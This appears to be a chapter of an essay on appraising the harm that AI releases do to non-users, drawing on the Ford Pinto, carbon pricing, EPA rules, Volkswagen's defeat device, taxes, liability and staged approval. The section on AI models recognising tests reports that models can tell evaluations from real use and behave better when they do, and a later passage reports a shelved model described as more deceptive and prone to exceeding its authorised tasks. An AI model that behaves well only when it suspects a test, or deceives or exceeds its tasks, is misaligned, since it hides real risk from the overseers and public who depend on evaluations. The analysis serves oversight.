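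The size of developers' past forecasting errors may carry over to a new model better than past rates of harm do. A developer that has usually underestimated misuse by half will probably do so again, even if the misuse takes a new form. This is a guess until somebody collects the forecasts. In the meantime, a reviewer can ask the developer a question from the Department for Transport's panel, "what would need to be true for this to be a bad decision". For the agent, one answer is that attackers make twice as many attempts as the developer assumed.

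## How values, boundaries and tests have been manipulated

An appraisal can mislead even when every forecast in it is sound. Somebody who wants a particular answer can change the monetary value assigned to a death, leave out a group of victims, or measure harm with a test that doesn't resemble real use. Intent to mislead is often hard to prove, and in the most famous case the usual accusation is largely wrong.

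### The Ford memo

In 1973 the carmaker Ford prepared a memo for the road safety regulator NHTSA about fires caused by leaking fuel. Mother Jones' *Benefits and Costs Relating to Fuel Leakage* (1977) reprinted the calculation:

| | Number | Value each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burn deaths prevented | 180 | $200,000 | $36.0 million |
| Serious burn injuries prevented | 180 | $67,000 | $12.1 million |
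| Burned vehicles prevented | 2,100 | $700 | $1.5 million |
| All benefits | | | $49.5 million |
| Cost of safer fuel systems | 12.5 million | $11 | $137.5 million |

Mother Jones' *Pinto Madness* (1977) accused Ford of relying on a cost-benefit analysis to keep selling the Pinto, a small car whose fuel tank could rupture when another car hit it from behind. The ratio of benefits to costs in that analysis was 0.36. The magazine estimated that Pinto fires had killed at least 500 people. In 1978 a California jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages to a boy severely burned in a Pinto fire, which the judge cut to $3.5 million.

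The law professor Gary Schwartz corrected the story in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991). Ford wrote the memo to argue against a proposed federal rule, and it concerned fires after rollovers, not rear-end crashes. The 12.5 million vehicles it counted came from all manufacturers. The memo estimated costs to society, not what Ford would pay in lawsuits. The Pinto had already been on sale since 1970, so Ford did not use the memo to decide the car's design.

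NHTSA found 27 deaths in rear-end Pinto fires up to mid-1977, far fewer than the magazine had claimed. *Polishing up the Pinto* (2005), which draws on Schwartz, gives a rate of 7.0 fatal accidents with fire per million Pintos each year, compared with 7.3 for small cars in general. But the Pinto's death rate in rear-end fires alone was about a fifth higher than that of comparable cars.

Even with the story corrected, the memo's value of $200,000 per death was far too low. Viscusi (2015), in *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*, traces the figure to the compensation courts typically awarded to a victim's estate, which mainly replaced lost income. Mother Jones traces it to NHTSA, which in 1972 had put the cost of a death at $200,725, including only $10,000 for the victim's pain and suffering. Neither method measures what people would pay to avoid a small risk of dying.

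The safer fuel systems would have broken even if each death had been valued at about $690,000. The value used in America today, $14.2 million per death, is worth roughly $1.8 million in 1972 money. Using it would raise the benefits to about $345 million, two and a half times the cost. Americans were poorer then, so a somewhat lower value would be fair, but the memo's conclusion would hold only if the value were more than 60 per cent lower.

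The number of injuries Ford assumed affected the result as much as the price it put on a death. Ford assumed one serious burn injury for each death, but a burn specialist told Mother Jones that there were actually about ten. With 1,800 injuries at Ford's price of $67,000 each, the benefits come to $158 million, which is more than the cost.

Outsiders could check these figures because Ford had put them in writing for a regulator, and other companies may have learned to write less down. Viscusi (2000), in *Corporate Risk Analysis*, presented almost 500 people eligible for jury service with hypothetical cases. Participants awarded punitive damages more often when the company had weighed risks against costs. They also awarded larger sums when the company had analysed the risks more responsibly by placing a higher value on life.

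General Motors later failed for years to fix a faulty ignition switch. Viscusi calculated that preventing the 13 deaths the company acknowledged would have been worth $118 million, more than the roughly $100 million cost of a recall. The administrator of the compensation scheme eventually accepted claims for at least 50 deaths. Juries had punished the company for earlier risk analyses, and Viscusi thinks fear of lawsuits may have helped create a culture in which staff avoided describing dangers plainly.

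An AI developer has the same reason not to record how many non-users it expects a release to hurt. A legal duty to appraise harm would weaken that reason, because a jury could no longer treat the existence of an appraisal as a sign of callousness.

### Carbon prices that change with the government

Governments, like companies, choose convenient values. In the United States, the official price of a tonne of carbon dioxide has changed with each recent administration. The table applies those prices to a hypothetical rule that costs $400 million and prevents 10 million tonnes of emissions.

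| Administration | Price per tonne | Value of the emissions prevented | Net value of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obama | About $50 | $500 million | +$100 million |
| Trump, first term | About $7 | $70 million | −$330 million |
| Biden, from 2023 | About $190 | $1,900 million | +$1,500 million |
| Trump, second term | Usually none | Not priced | −$400 million, plus an unpriced benefit |

The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, compared the first two prices in *Social Cost of Carbon* (2020). Both used a 3 per cent discount rate, and the price fell by 86 per cent because officials stopped counting damage outside the United States. The officials also reported a value of about $1 using a 7 per cent discount rate.

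In January 2025 President Trump withdrew the government's carbon prices, and in May the White House told agencies to stop putting a money value on greenhouse gas emissions unless the law required it.

New evidence can justify changing the price the US government puts on carbon emissions, and the increase under Biden partly reflected newer research on damage from warming. The price fell in Trump's first term partly because the government stopped counting damage abroad. New evidence didn't justify that change, since the damage was as well documented as before.

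Courts have sometimes objected when an agency gives an effect no value. NHTSA set fuel economy standards without putting a dollar value on carbon emissions, arguing that the estimates varied too widely. In 2008 a federal appeals court accepted that the estimates varied but held that the value was "certainly not zero".

### Health benefits without a price

The US Environmental Protection Agency made the same argument about air pollution in January 2026. In its analysis of new standards for gas turbines, EPA (2026) argued that its past practice had given the public "a false sense of precision" about the health effects of fine particles and ozone. It would keep estimating emissions but would put no money value on the health benefits until it was confident enough in its models. A spokesperson quoted in Axios' *The fallout from EPA's pollution shift* (2026) said this did not mean ignoring health,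 and the agency promised to resume valuing those benefits once updated models met "rigorous" standards.

EPA's concern about averages is reasonable, since it often used a single value per ton regardless of where the pollution was emitted, but it could publish a range instead.

Hubbell and Krupnick (2026) point out in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* that EPA's software has produced such ranges for years and that several scientific panels have reviewed its methods. Hubbell led the team that built the software, so he is partly defending his own work. Hubbell and Krupnick also found that the agency wrote only six lines about the uncertainty in industry's costs and still published those costs in dollars.

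EPA also doubts that anyone can reliably value cleaner air where pollution is already below the national limit. Hubbell and Krupnick reply that expert panels have consistently supported counting harm at low concentrations. When EPA announced a stricter limit on fine particles in 2024, it said the limit would bring up to $46 billion in net health benefits in 2032.

Reporting tons of emissions is a poor substitute. The Salata Institute's *Ignoring Lifesaving When Regulating Air Pollution* explains that people can tell almost nothing about health effects from emissions figures without working out who breathes the pollution.

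Putting a price on the emissions probably would not have reversed the comparison between the new turbine standards and the old ones. EPA's tables imply that total emissions of nitrogen oxides from 2027 to 2032 will be between 765 tons lower and 220 tons higher under the new standards than under the old ones. At the damage per tonne that Qiang and colleagues estimated for the turbines in Mississippi, that is between an $18 million benefit and a $5 million harm. Industry's estimated saving is larger, at $34 million to $87 million.

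The dollar value of health benefits matters much more for judging a stricter standard. According to *EPA moves to stop considering economic benefits of cleaner air*, the agency's 2024 analysis of turbine standards valued those benefits at $27 million to $92 million a year. Without such a figure in the final analysis, a reader cannot tell whether the stricter version would have been worth its cost.

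Outside researchers can supply some of the missing numbers. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding*, published in November 2026, found that the health benefits lost through EPA's repeal of greenhouse gas standards for power plants were worth more than double the agency's estimate of the cost savings.

### Moving harm across the ratio

As with the pavement robots, counting harm as a cost rather than subtracting it from the benefits changes the benefit-cost ratio but not the net value. Suppose a release brings £300 million of benefits, costs the developer £50 million, and does £150 million of harm to non-users. The ratio is 3 if the harm is subtracted from the benefits and 1.5 if it is added to the costs, but the net value is £100 million either way.

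| Treatment of the harm | Ratio | Net value (£ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Subtracted from benefits | (300 − 150) / 50 = 3.0 | 100 |
| Added to costs | 300 / (50 + 150) = 1.5 | 100 |
| Left out | 300 / 50 = 6.0 | 250 |

Suppose a restricted version would bring £260 million of benefits, cost £120 million to run and harm nobody. Its benefit-cost ratio is 2.2 and its net value is £140 million, so society does better with it than with the full release. A developer that prefers the full release can subtract the harm from benefits and report a ratio of 3.0 for the full release against 2.2 for the restricted version.

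Subtracting harm from benefits, instead of adding it to costs, inflates the benefit-cost ratio most when the developer's own costs are small, as they often are for software. With £160 million of benefits, £5 million of costs and £150 million of harm, subtracting the harm gives a comfortable-looking ratio of 2.0, while adding it to costs gives 1.03. The net value is only £5 million either way, and would disappear if harm were just over 3 per cent higher than forecast.

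British transport appraisal had a milder version of this problem, without any deception. Until 2011, analysts treated the extra fuel tax a road would raise as a reduction in its cost. If a road cost £100 million, brought £200 million of benefits and raised £20 million in tax, its benefit-cost ratio was 200 / 80, or 2.5. A railway with the same cost and benefits that reduced fuel tax by £20 million had a ratio of 200 / 120, or 1.7. Officials then moved the tax to the benefits side, which changes the ratios to 2.2 and 1.8 but leaves the net values the same.

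### Effects left out and effects added

Leaving an effect out is simpler than moving it, and one excuse is that the proposal was not aimed at it. When EPA limited mercury from power stations, it estimated the cost at $9.6 billion a year. It could price only $4 million to $6 million of benefits from reducing mercury and similar pollutants, according to the Supreme Court's opinion in *Michigan v. EPA* (2015). The same equipment also removed fine particles, which raised the estimated benefits to between $37 billion and $90 billion. Hubbell and Krupnick recount that during Trump's first term the agency argued that these side benefits should not count.

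That argument would be especially damaging in an AI appraisal. Hardly any developer intends to affect pedestrians, fraud victims or a data centre's neighbours, so an appraisal limited to intended effects would leave out nearly all the harm to non-users.

The period an analyst chooses can also hide costs. EPA's turbine analysis counts fuel savings over the 30-year life of each turbine that gets a looser limit, but counts the running costs of pollution controls on other turbines only until 2032. EPA acknowledges that this leaves out some later costs. Counting those running costs for 30 years too would raise the total cost from $19 million to about $65 million at a 3 per cent discount rate. Instead of saving $34 million to $87 million, industry would end up somewhere between a loss of about $11 million and a saving of about $42 million. EPA thinks it has probably overestimated the yearly costs,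 so the true result may be somewhat better, but it should have used the same period for costs and savings.

Promoters can make the opposite mistake by adding benefits that belong to nobody in particular. In transport, these "wider economic benefits" include new investment near a station and higher productivity when firms move closer together. Some are real, but the Department for Transport's review panel explains that jobs and investment attracted to one place often leave another, so British analysts exclude them unless evidence shows that the gains and losses don't cancel out.

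In 2013 the company building the HS2 high-speed railway published a study by the consultancy KPMG, which estimated that the line would add £15 billion a year to the British economy. Economists objected that the statistics could not support that figure. The BBC then used a freedom of information request to obtain results missing from the published study, and these showed that more than 50 places would lose out.

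Someone might similarly claim that firms which adopt an AI product will gain £100 million in profitable sales. If they take £90 million of that from competitors, the gain to society is £10 million. If the release also causes £30 million of harm to non-users, it does more harm than good, even before counting its costs. Anyone who counts benefits that spread through the economy should also count harms that do, such as every firm's spending on extra security.

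### Volkswagen's two sets of emissions

An appraisal with fair values and complete boundaries still depends on measurements, and the people being measured may know when a test is under way. From 2008 to 2015, Volkswagen sold about 482,000 diesel cars in the United States with software that detected emissions tests. It used signals such as speed and the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves when a car is on a laboratory's rollers. The software ran the pollution controls fully during tests and turned them down on the road. Regulators call this a defeat device, and Volkswagen eventually admitted fitting it to about 11 million cars worldwide.

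The American limit was 0.07 grams of nitrogen oxides per mile, or 840 grams a year for a car driven 12,000 miles. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) found that a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit on the road. At that rate, it would emit 13 to 29 kilograms a year. An estimate of harm to bystanders based on the laboratory result would have been too low by the same factor.

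Steven Barrett and colleagues estimated in *Impact of the Volkswagen Emissions Control Defeat Device on US Public Health* (2015) that the extra pollution would cause 59 early deaths in the United States, with a range of 10 to 150. They valued the deaths at $450 million, or about $930 per car. The toll was higher in Europe, where diesel cars are more common. In *Public Health Impacts of Excess NOx Emissions from Volkswagen Diesel Passenger Vehicles in Germany* (2017), Guillaume Chossière and colleagues attributed 1,200 early deaths to the affected cars sold in Germany. About 60 per cent of those deaths were in other countries.

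Researchers at West Virginia University uncovered the gap while testing American diesel cars for a research group that expected the cars to be a clean example for Europe. They fitted three cars with portable instruments and drove them through cities, over mountains and along motorways. The two Volkswagens had met the emissions limit in the laboratory but far exceeded it on the road. The third car, from another manufacturer, mostly stayed near the limit, so faulty instruments were an unlikely explanation.

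Outside measurements revealed the gap between Volkswagen cars' emissions in tests and on the road, but they did not get the company to explain it. Volkswagen blamed technical faults for more than a year and recalled cars for a repair that did not solve the problem. It confessed in September 2015, after regulators with the power to block sales refused to approve its 2016 models.

A test can also mislead when nobody cheats. *Impacts and Mitigation of Excess Diesel-Related NOx Emissions in 11 Major Vehicle Markets* (2017), by Susan Anenberg and colleagues, attributed about 38,000 early deaths in 2015 to diesel vehicles that polluted more on the road than official limits allowed. Volkswagen's cars caused only a small share of these deaths. Many manufacturers had built vehicles whose emissions were low in gentle laboratory conditions and much higher elsewhere.

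### When an AI model recognises a test

AI developers run most of the safety tests on their own models. They choose which tests to run, which version of the model to test and which results to publish. An appraisal that takes a rate of harm from those results therefore has much the same weakness as one that relied on Volkswagen's laboratory figures.

An AI model can behave differently in tests without anyone writing a defeat device into it. Some of the text that models learn from describes AI tests, and the tests often contain clues, such as artificial scenarios or suspiciously convenient chances to misbehave. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Joe Needham, Giles Edkins and colleagues, 2025) found that leading models could distinguish tests from real use much better than chance, though not quite as well as people could.

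There is evidence that AI models sometimes behave differently when they recognise a test. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), researchers from OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research studied models that secretly broke rules in artificial scenarios. The models did this less often when their written reasoning mentioned that the situation might be a test. Training against this behaviour greatly reduced it but also made the models mention tests more often, so some of the improvement may not carry over to real use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, and that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release.

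The possible error is easy to calculate. Suppose a model causes harm in 1 per cent of real sessions. In tests it recognises 80 per cent of the scenarios and causes no harm in those, while in the rest it behaves as it would in real use. Then:

measured rate = (1 − 0.8) × 1% = 0.2%

An appraisal that used the measured rate to forecast £40 million of harm should have forecast £200 million. Running more of the same tests would not correct this error, because it would only make the measured rate more precise.

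The comparison with Volkswagen has limits. Its engineers deliberately deceived regulators, whereas AI developers published much of the evidence about their own models. Anyone with the right instruments can also measure a car's emissions, but a model's behaviour varies with the task, and a model may detect a test without acting any differently. The 80 per cent in the example is invented, and nobody has a reliable general figure for how much test results understate harm.

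### Safeguards and their weak points

Official values prevent a promoter from inventing a low price for a death, but they wouldn't necessarily have stopped Ford, which by Mother Jones' account used the regulator's figure. They also can't stop a government from changing the figure for political reasons. A published method, independent reviewers and a fixed timetable for updates make such changes easier to spot. When a government changes a value, analysts should show results at both the old and new values for a few years.

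A fixed table of effects makes omissions visible. With the UK government's appraisal summary table, a department that stopped putting a monetary value on deaths from pollution would still have to describe them. A similar table for AI systems could have permanent rows for injuries, fraud, privacy, pollution and losses abroad. A developer that left a row without a number would have to explain why.

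British officials must also calculate net present value alongside the benefit-cost ratio, which exposes any shifting of harm between the two sides of the ratio. HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025* (2026) reports further changes meant to stop decisions from depending on a single number. Officials may no longer reject a proposal just because its ratio falls below some threshold, and they should compare ratios only between options with the same objectives. The Department for Transport's panel, however, thinks ratios are mostly comparable across different kinds of transport spending. Removing the threshold gives promoters less reason to push a ratio from 1.9 to 2.1, but it also makes a weak project easier to argue for on vaguer grounds.

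The British government now publishes business cases for major projects, but outsiders need to see the calculations as well as the conclusions to expose manipulation. EPA's tables of yearly costs made it possible to extend the running costs to 30 years, whereas finding the places that would lose from HS2 took a freedom of information request. An AI developer may have good reasons to withhold details that would help attackers, but it could still publish its values, its list of effects and the formula that connects them, and let an independent reviewer check the rest.

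Europe responded to the Volkswagen scandal by adding road tests to its laboratory tests from 2017. At first it allowed new cars to emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road, so even a test in real use can be lenient. For AI, the nearest equivalent is to measure harm during a limited release, using logs and complaints that an outside body can inspect. Such a trial can hurt people who never agreed to take part, as the false tip to the Philadelphia police showed on a small scale, so it should start with tasks where mistakes can be undone.

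## Turning the appraisal into a decision

Even an appraisal that nobody has manipulated may not change the decision. The firm in the pavement-robot example could accept every figure and still go ahead, because it would make £1.0 million while non-users bore £3.3 million of net harm. Governments can address this by charging the firm for the harm it is expected to do, making it pay for the harm it actually does, or forbidding the deployment until a regulator approves it.

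### Charges equal to the harm

Under a Pigouvian tax, a firm pays for each unit of a harmful activity at a rate equal to the harm that one more unit does to other people. If the town charged the robot firm £3.3 million, its profit would become a loss of £2.3 million. The firm could recover at most £2.0 million by raising its fees, so it would still lose £0.3 million, the same amount the town as a whole would lose. The firm would then drop the plan out of financial self-interest.

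A charge can also lead a firm to make its product safer. Suppose a speed limiter costs £0.5 million and halves the number of injuries. Without a charge, the firm has no reason to buy it. If the firm is charged £10,000 per injury, the limiter saves it £1.2 million in charges, and installing it turns the town's loss of £0.3 million into a gain of £0.4 million.

Stockholm tested this idea on traffic. From January to July 2006, drivers paid up to 20 kronor (about £1.50) each time they crossed the boundary of the inner city on a weekday. Traffic across the boundary fell by about a fifth, and queues on the main approaches shortened by a third or more. Most of the traffic returned when the trial ended, then fell again when the charge became permanent in August 2007, so the charge almost certainly caused the reduction. In *A cost-benefit analysis of the Stockholm congestion charging system* (2009),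 Jonas Eliasson estimated that the benefits would repay the investment in about four years. But drivers as a group paid more than their saved time was worth, so whether they gained depended on how the government spent the money.

The right charge equals the harm one more driver does to others after the charge has reduced traffic. Suppose that before the charge, a driver delays others by 500 seconds in total. If their time is worth £10 an hour, the harm is £1.39. With less traffic, the delay might be 300 seconds and the right charge 83p.

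Of the harms from AI, pollution is the best suited to charges. For the Mississippi gas turbines, a charge per tonne of nitrogen oxides would give the operator a strong reason to treat the exhaust. A charge per kilowatt-hour could raise as much money, but treating the exhaust would not lower the operator's bill.

Charges work badly against misuse. The hypothetical AI agent added about 20p of harm per session on average, but only one session in 1,000 was an attempted intrusion. A 20p charge will stop a teacher whose session is worth 15p to her, but not a thief who expects £75 from an attempt that costs £20. If the developer has published the weights, nobody can count the sessions to charge for them.

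Faivre and Cen find a weakness in each tax they consider. A tax on purchased AI services would not cover most of the training of new models, and might push large firms to build their own systems. A tax on electricity and water at data centres would cover training too, but some operators would move elsewhere. A tax on unusually high profits, which they consider for the most dangerous models, would raise money from the companies that gain most, but those companies would pay as much tax on a careful release as on a reckless one.

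Supporters' best argument for a tax is that it is easier to introduce than other measures. Tax authorities already know how to collect and audit, and the US Congress can pass a tax by simple majority when other AI laws would stall. But this doesn't ensure that the rate matches the harm, and victims receive the revenue only if the law earmarks it for them.

Some American states have started with data centres' demand for electricity. According to Faivre and Cen, Virginia's lawmakers have approved what appears to be the first US tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. For up to 12 years, a large data centre in Ohio must pay for at least 85 per cent of the capacity it reserves, even if it uses less. The Ohio rule protects households from paying for power lines that a data centre asked for and then didn't need, but it does not charge for pollution.

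### Liability and insurance

A regulator has to estimate harm in advance to set a charge, whereas a court only has to measure harm that has already happened. If courts made a developer compensate every victim in full, the developer's expected payments would equal the expected harm, and it would have the right incentive even if the regulator knew nothing about the model.

Driverless taxis come fairly close to this. A pedestrian knows which company's car hit her, and one injury claim is small compared with the company's assets. Victims of AI-assisted fraud can rarely find out which model was used, and if only one in ten wins a claim, the developer pays for a tenth of the harm. Courts could make up the difference by multiplying damages by ten, but this works only if the developer can afford to pay.

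Steven Shavell analysed that limit in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Suppose a release would earn £500 million and has a 1 per cent chance of causing £100 billion of losses. The expected loss is £1 billion, which exceeds the earnings, so the release shouldn't go ahead. But a developer with assets of £5 billion can't pay more than that, so it expects to pay only £50 million and releases the system. It also rejects a £60 million safeguard that would halve the chance of the losses, because the safeguard would reduce its own expected payments by only £25 million, even though it would reduce expected losses by £500 million.

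Compulsory insurance would help if insurers offered it. A fair premium for £100 billion of cover would be £1 billion. That is more than the release would earn, so the developer would cancel the release. But Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) note in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* that major insurers have been trying to exclude AI from their corporate policies. American nuclear operators offer a partial model. Each buys $500 million of private cover per site, and after a larger accident they all contribute to a shared pool of about $16 billion. Sharing the cost gives each operator a reason to care about the others' safety, but the law caps their liability at roughly the size of the pool, so the public still bears the risk of the largest losses.

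Liability also has to fall on whoever can prevent the harm, which may be the developer's customer. Choi cites an IBM survey in which 97 per cent of organisations reporting AI-related security incidents lacked proper access controls. A firm that gives an agent free access to its network is often better placed to prevent a break-in than the company that trained the model. In Choi's model, a firm facing heavy losses may use a more capable system less widely, which also protects outsiders.

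### Approval after a limited test

Liability also gives too weak an incentive when a developer believes that its system is safe. Guerreiro and colleagues studied this problem in a model with two periods, one developer and a population of identical households. Users benefit from the system, but each additional user adds to a harm of unknown size that everybody suffers. The developer is a monopolist that charges users everything the system is worth to them.

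The developer is also at least as optimistic as the regulator about the harm. Neither accepts the other's view, and the regulator can't observe what the developer believes. In the first period, the developer can release the system to everyone or test it on part of the population. In the second, it can use whatever it has learned to decide whether to release the system widely or withdraw it.

A bigger test is more likely to reveal the harm. If m people take part and κ people would be enough for certainty, then:

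chance of learning = (m / κ)^α, with α below 1

Because α is below 1, the first participants add the most information. The best size for a test, up to a maximum of κ, is:

m = κ × (α × Λ × N / κ)^(1 / (1 − α))

Here N is the population and Λ (lambda) is the expected later gain per person from an informed decision, divided by the expected net loss from each test user now.

Suppose a system is worth £100 per period to each of a million people, and either harms nobody or does £1,000 of harm to others per user. The regulator puts the chance of harm at 50 per cent, while the developer puts it at 20 per cent. A test on 500,000 people would show for certain whether the system is harmful. The second period counts four times as much as the first because it lasts longer, and α is 0.5.

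The regulator expects each test user to cost society £400, which is £500 of expected harm minus the £100 benefit. The expected later gain is 4 × 50% × £100, or £200 per person, so Λ is 0.5 and the best test has 125,000 users. The table compares that limit with other policies, assuming the developer suffers none of the harm.

| Policy | Users in first period | Society's gain if the regulator is right (£ million) | If the developer is right (£ million) |
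|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000,000 | −2,000 | −500 |
| Developer pays for actual harm | 500,000 | 0 | +270 |
| Charge for expected harm | 320,000 | +32 | +224 |
| Limit, then approval | 125,000 | +50 | +148 |

Making the developer pay for actual harm fails because the developer expects to pay £200 per user, while the regulator thinks £500 is more realistic. Testing therefore looks cheap to the developer, and it tests on 500,000 people. A developer that put the chance of harm below 10 per cent would expect to pay less than £100 per user and would release the system to everyone at once.

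A charge of £500 per user, revised after the test, accounts for the cost of testing but doesn't correct the developer's optimism about the result. The developer thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the system is harmless, so it overvalues the test and runs it on too many people. The regulator could charge optimistic developers more, but it would have to know what they believe, and if asked, they would pretend to be pessimistic to pay less. In an earlier version of their paper, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025) also showed that a developer that can't pay more than its sales revenue will generally test on too many people, even when it agrees with the regulator about the risk.

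A limit avoids the problem because the developer in this example wants to test on at least 125,000 people whatever it privately believes. The regulator sets the limit, looks at the results, then approves the system or orders its withdrawal. In the model, this produces the best possible outcome by the regulator's estimate of the risk.

The last column of the table shows how much depends on that estimate. If the developer's 20 per cent is correct, the limit is the worst of the three active policies, because it makes the test too small and leaves a safe system unreleased half the time. Guerreiro and colleagues judge every policy by the regulator's beliefs, so the model can't show whether regulators' beliefs are usually better than developers'. They may be, since developers have a financial reason to be optimistic, but regulators can be too cautious, and companies may influence them.

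The regulator also has to know how much users benefit and how quickly a test reveals harm. Nobody has measured that speed for an AI system, and a limited test, like a hosted trial, can miss criminal misuse and rare disasters. If the regulator assumes a system is safe because the test found no harm, its decision after the test will be no better than the one it made before.

Withdrawal has to be possible too. When the first release can't be undone, the model's optimal policy reduces to a single decision, which is to allow the release only if its expected benefits at least equal its expected harm.

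The 2026 version assumes the system has already been designed. In a version revised in September 2024, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) let the developer choose how far to depart from existing technology. They found that testing and approval then no longer guaranteed an efficient result, because the developer might build something too risky. In another early version, they found that neither approval nor mandatory testing was enough, but that testing combined with liability came close to the best outcome even when the developer's liability was limited. The latest result is therefore not a reason to drop liability, which can influence what developers build before approval controls what reaches the public.

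Finance regulators have used limited tests since 2015, when Britain's Financial Conduct Authority began letting firms try new products on small groups of customers. More than 50 regulators have followed. Guerreiro and colleagues also cite Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 as a test of the kind they describe. But Anthropic chose the size of that test itself, so the example shows that developers sometimes see value in a limited release, but doesn't show that they choose the same limit a regulator would.

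### What companies and governments do now

Developers' safety frameworks mostly set conditions for release without counting the benefits. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) concerns "severe harm", which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. The hypothetical agent's £40 million a year of added losses is thousands of times too small to meet that definition. When Meta published its *Frontier AI Framework* (2025), it said it would consider both benefits and risks, but it gave no method for adding them up.

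These conditions can still stop a release. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI gave up revenue by holding it back, which is good evidence that an internal standard can constrain a company. It probably lost little revenue, though, because it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. A company can also apply a standard for a model's behaviour without estimating how many non-users the model would harm.

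Outside auditors are becoming more common, but they can check a forecast of harm to non-users only if the developer has made one. Neither the White House Accord nor a new Illinois law appears to require one. Under the accord, a set of voluntary commitments signed on 29 September 2026, six companies have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire auditors by the end of the year. Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The Illinois law, described in Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

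The draft SAFE AI Act in the US Congress comes closest to making developers pay. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that the bill would make them liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. That would seem to cover an agent that files a false police tip without being told to. It may not cover a fraudster who clones a voice, since the model would be doing what its user intended.

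In an April 2025 memorandum, the Office of Management and Budget told US federal agencies to assess "high-impact" AI systems before using them and to record their expected benefits, costs, and potential effects on privacy and civil rights. This requirement protects some non-users, such as a claimant whom an agency's software wrongly flags for fraud, but an agency can comply by describing the effects in words rather than numbers.

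| Practice | Main requirement | Count of harm to non-users before deployment? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's framework | Safeguards against severe harm | No |
| White House Accord | Safety teams and outside auditors | Not so far |
| Illinois law | Yearly independent audits from 2028 | Apparently not |
| Draft SAFE AI Act | Liability for unintended actions | No, but courts would measure losses afterwards |
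| US federal agencies | Impact assessment of high-impact systems | No |
| UK departments | Appraisal of major spending and regulation | Yes, where possible, for UK residents |

Only the British rules call for anything like the count in the earlier worked examples, and they don't apply to a private company's release. They would apply if a British regulator proposed a licensing scheme for such releases. A developer could then be subject to a rule based on a full appraisal even if it had never done one itself.

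### Choosing a decision rule

A decision-maker who has counted the harm still needs a rule for acting on it. The simplest rule is to choose the option with the highest net present value, or to do nothing if every option has a negative value. This works well when the harms are frequent and measurable, as with most effects of driverless taxis.

A benefit-cost ratio is useful mainly for rationing a fixed budget. A transport ministry with £100 million to spend can rank schemes by their benefits per pound. A developer that releases a model isn't spending a public budget, so a ratio adds little to the decision. The developer could also make the ratio look better by choosing whether to count harm as a cost or subtract it from the benefits.

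Even for public spending, British officials may no longer use a benefit-cost ratio as a pass mark. Under HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025 one year on*, a ratio below one does not automatically mean poor value for money. Civil Service World's *Shorter, better, fairer, stronger* welcomed the new wording because heavy reliance on ratios had worked against good projects outside London and the South East. Such projects may have benefits that analysts can't price.

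The unpriced effects of AI are often harms, such as lost privacy or damaged trust, so a system with a ratio above one may also be poor value. A developer that relies on unpriced benefits to justify a system with a weak result should give the switching value of those benefits. When the result looks good, reviewers should ask for the switching value of the unpriced harms.

Neither net value nor a ratio can settle a decision that depends on the probability of a disaster, because estimates of that probability are too uncertain. A regulator can instead set a safety limit first and compare costs and benefits only among the options that meet it. The UK government does something similar for pollution, where officials are expected to check whether a proposal is likely to breach a legal limit and, if so, include measures to prevent it.

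Suppose three ways of releasing the agent have these yearly effects:

| Option | Net value before disaster risk (£ million) | Added chance of a £100 billion attack | Net value after disaster risk (£ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | 90 | 0.005% to 0.05% | 85 to 40 |
| Staged release | 60 | 0.001% to 0.008% | 59 to 52 |
| Restricted access | 40 | 0.0005% to 0.004% | 39.5 to 36 |

Full release is £26 million better than staged release at the low estimates and £12 million worse at the high ones, so the totals don't show which is better. If the regulator allows at most a 0.01 per cent added chance and applies that limit to the high estimate, it must reject full release. Staged release then has the highest net value of the remaining options at both the low and high estimates.

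If the low estimates were correct, the limit would make society give up £26 million a year for protection it barely needed. The limit also can't replace the rest of the appraisal, since a fleet of pavement robots could meet every limit on deaths and still do more harm than good through minor injuries and blocked pavements.

A regulator should set the limit before it sees the developer's estimates. Otherwise the developer can argue for a limit of 0.06 per cent, just above its own highest figure, which all three options would pass.
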